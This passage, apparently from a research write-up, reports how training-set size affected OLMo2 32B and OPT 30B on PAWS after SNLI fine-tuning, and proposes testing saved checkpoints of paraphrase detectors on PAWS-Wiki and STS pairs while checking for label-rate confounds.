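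The training sets were also tiny, with at most 128 examples. More examples helped OLMo2 32B, whose PAWS score after SNLI training rose from 57.0% with 32 examples to 69.6% with 128. OPT 30B stayed near 50% throughout. Having so few examples may therefore explain some of OLMo2's errors, but there is little sign that a few dozen more would have helped OPT.

The same method would work for paraphrase detectors. A team could fine-tune several models on QQP, save copies of each at regular intervals, and test every copy on PAWS-Wiki, dissimilar STS pairs and a set of hard positives. Because some of those sets contain only one label, the team would also need to check that the correlations didn't just reflect changes in how often each model answered "yes".
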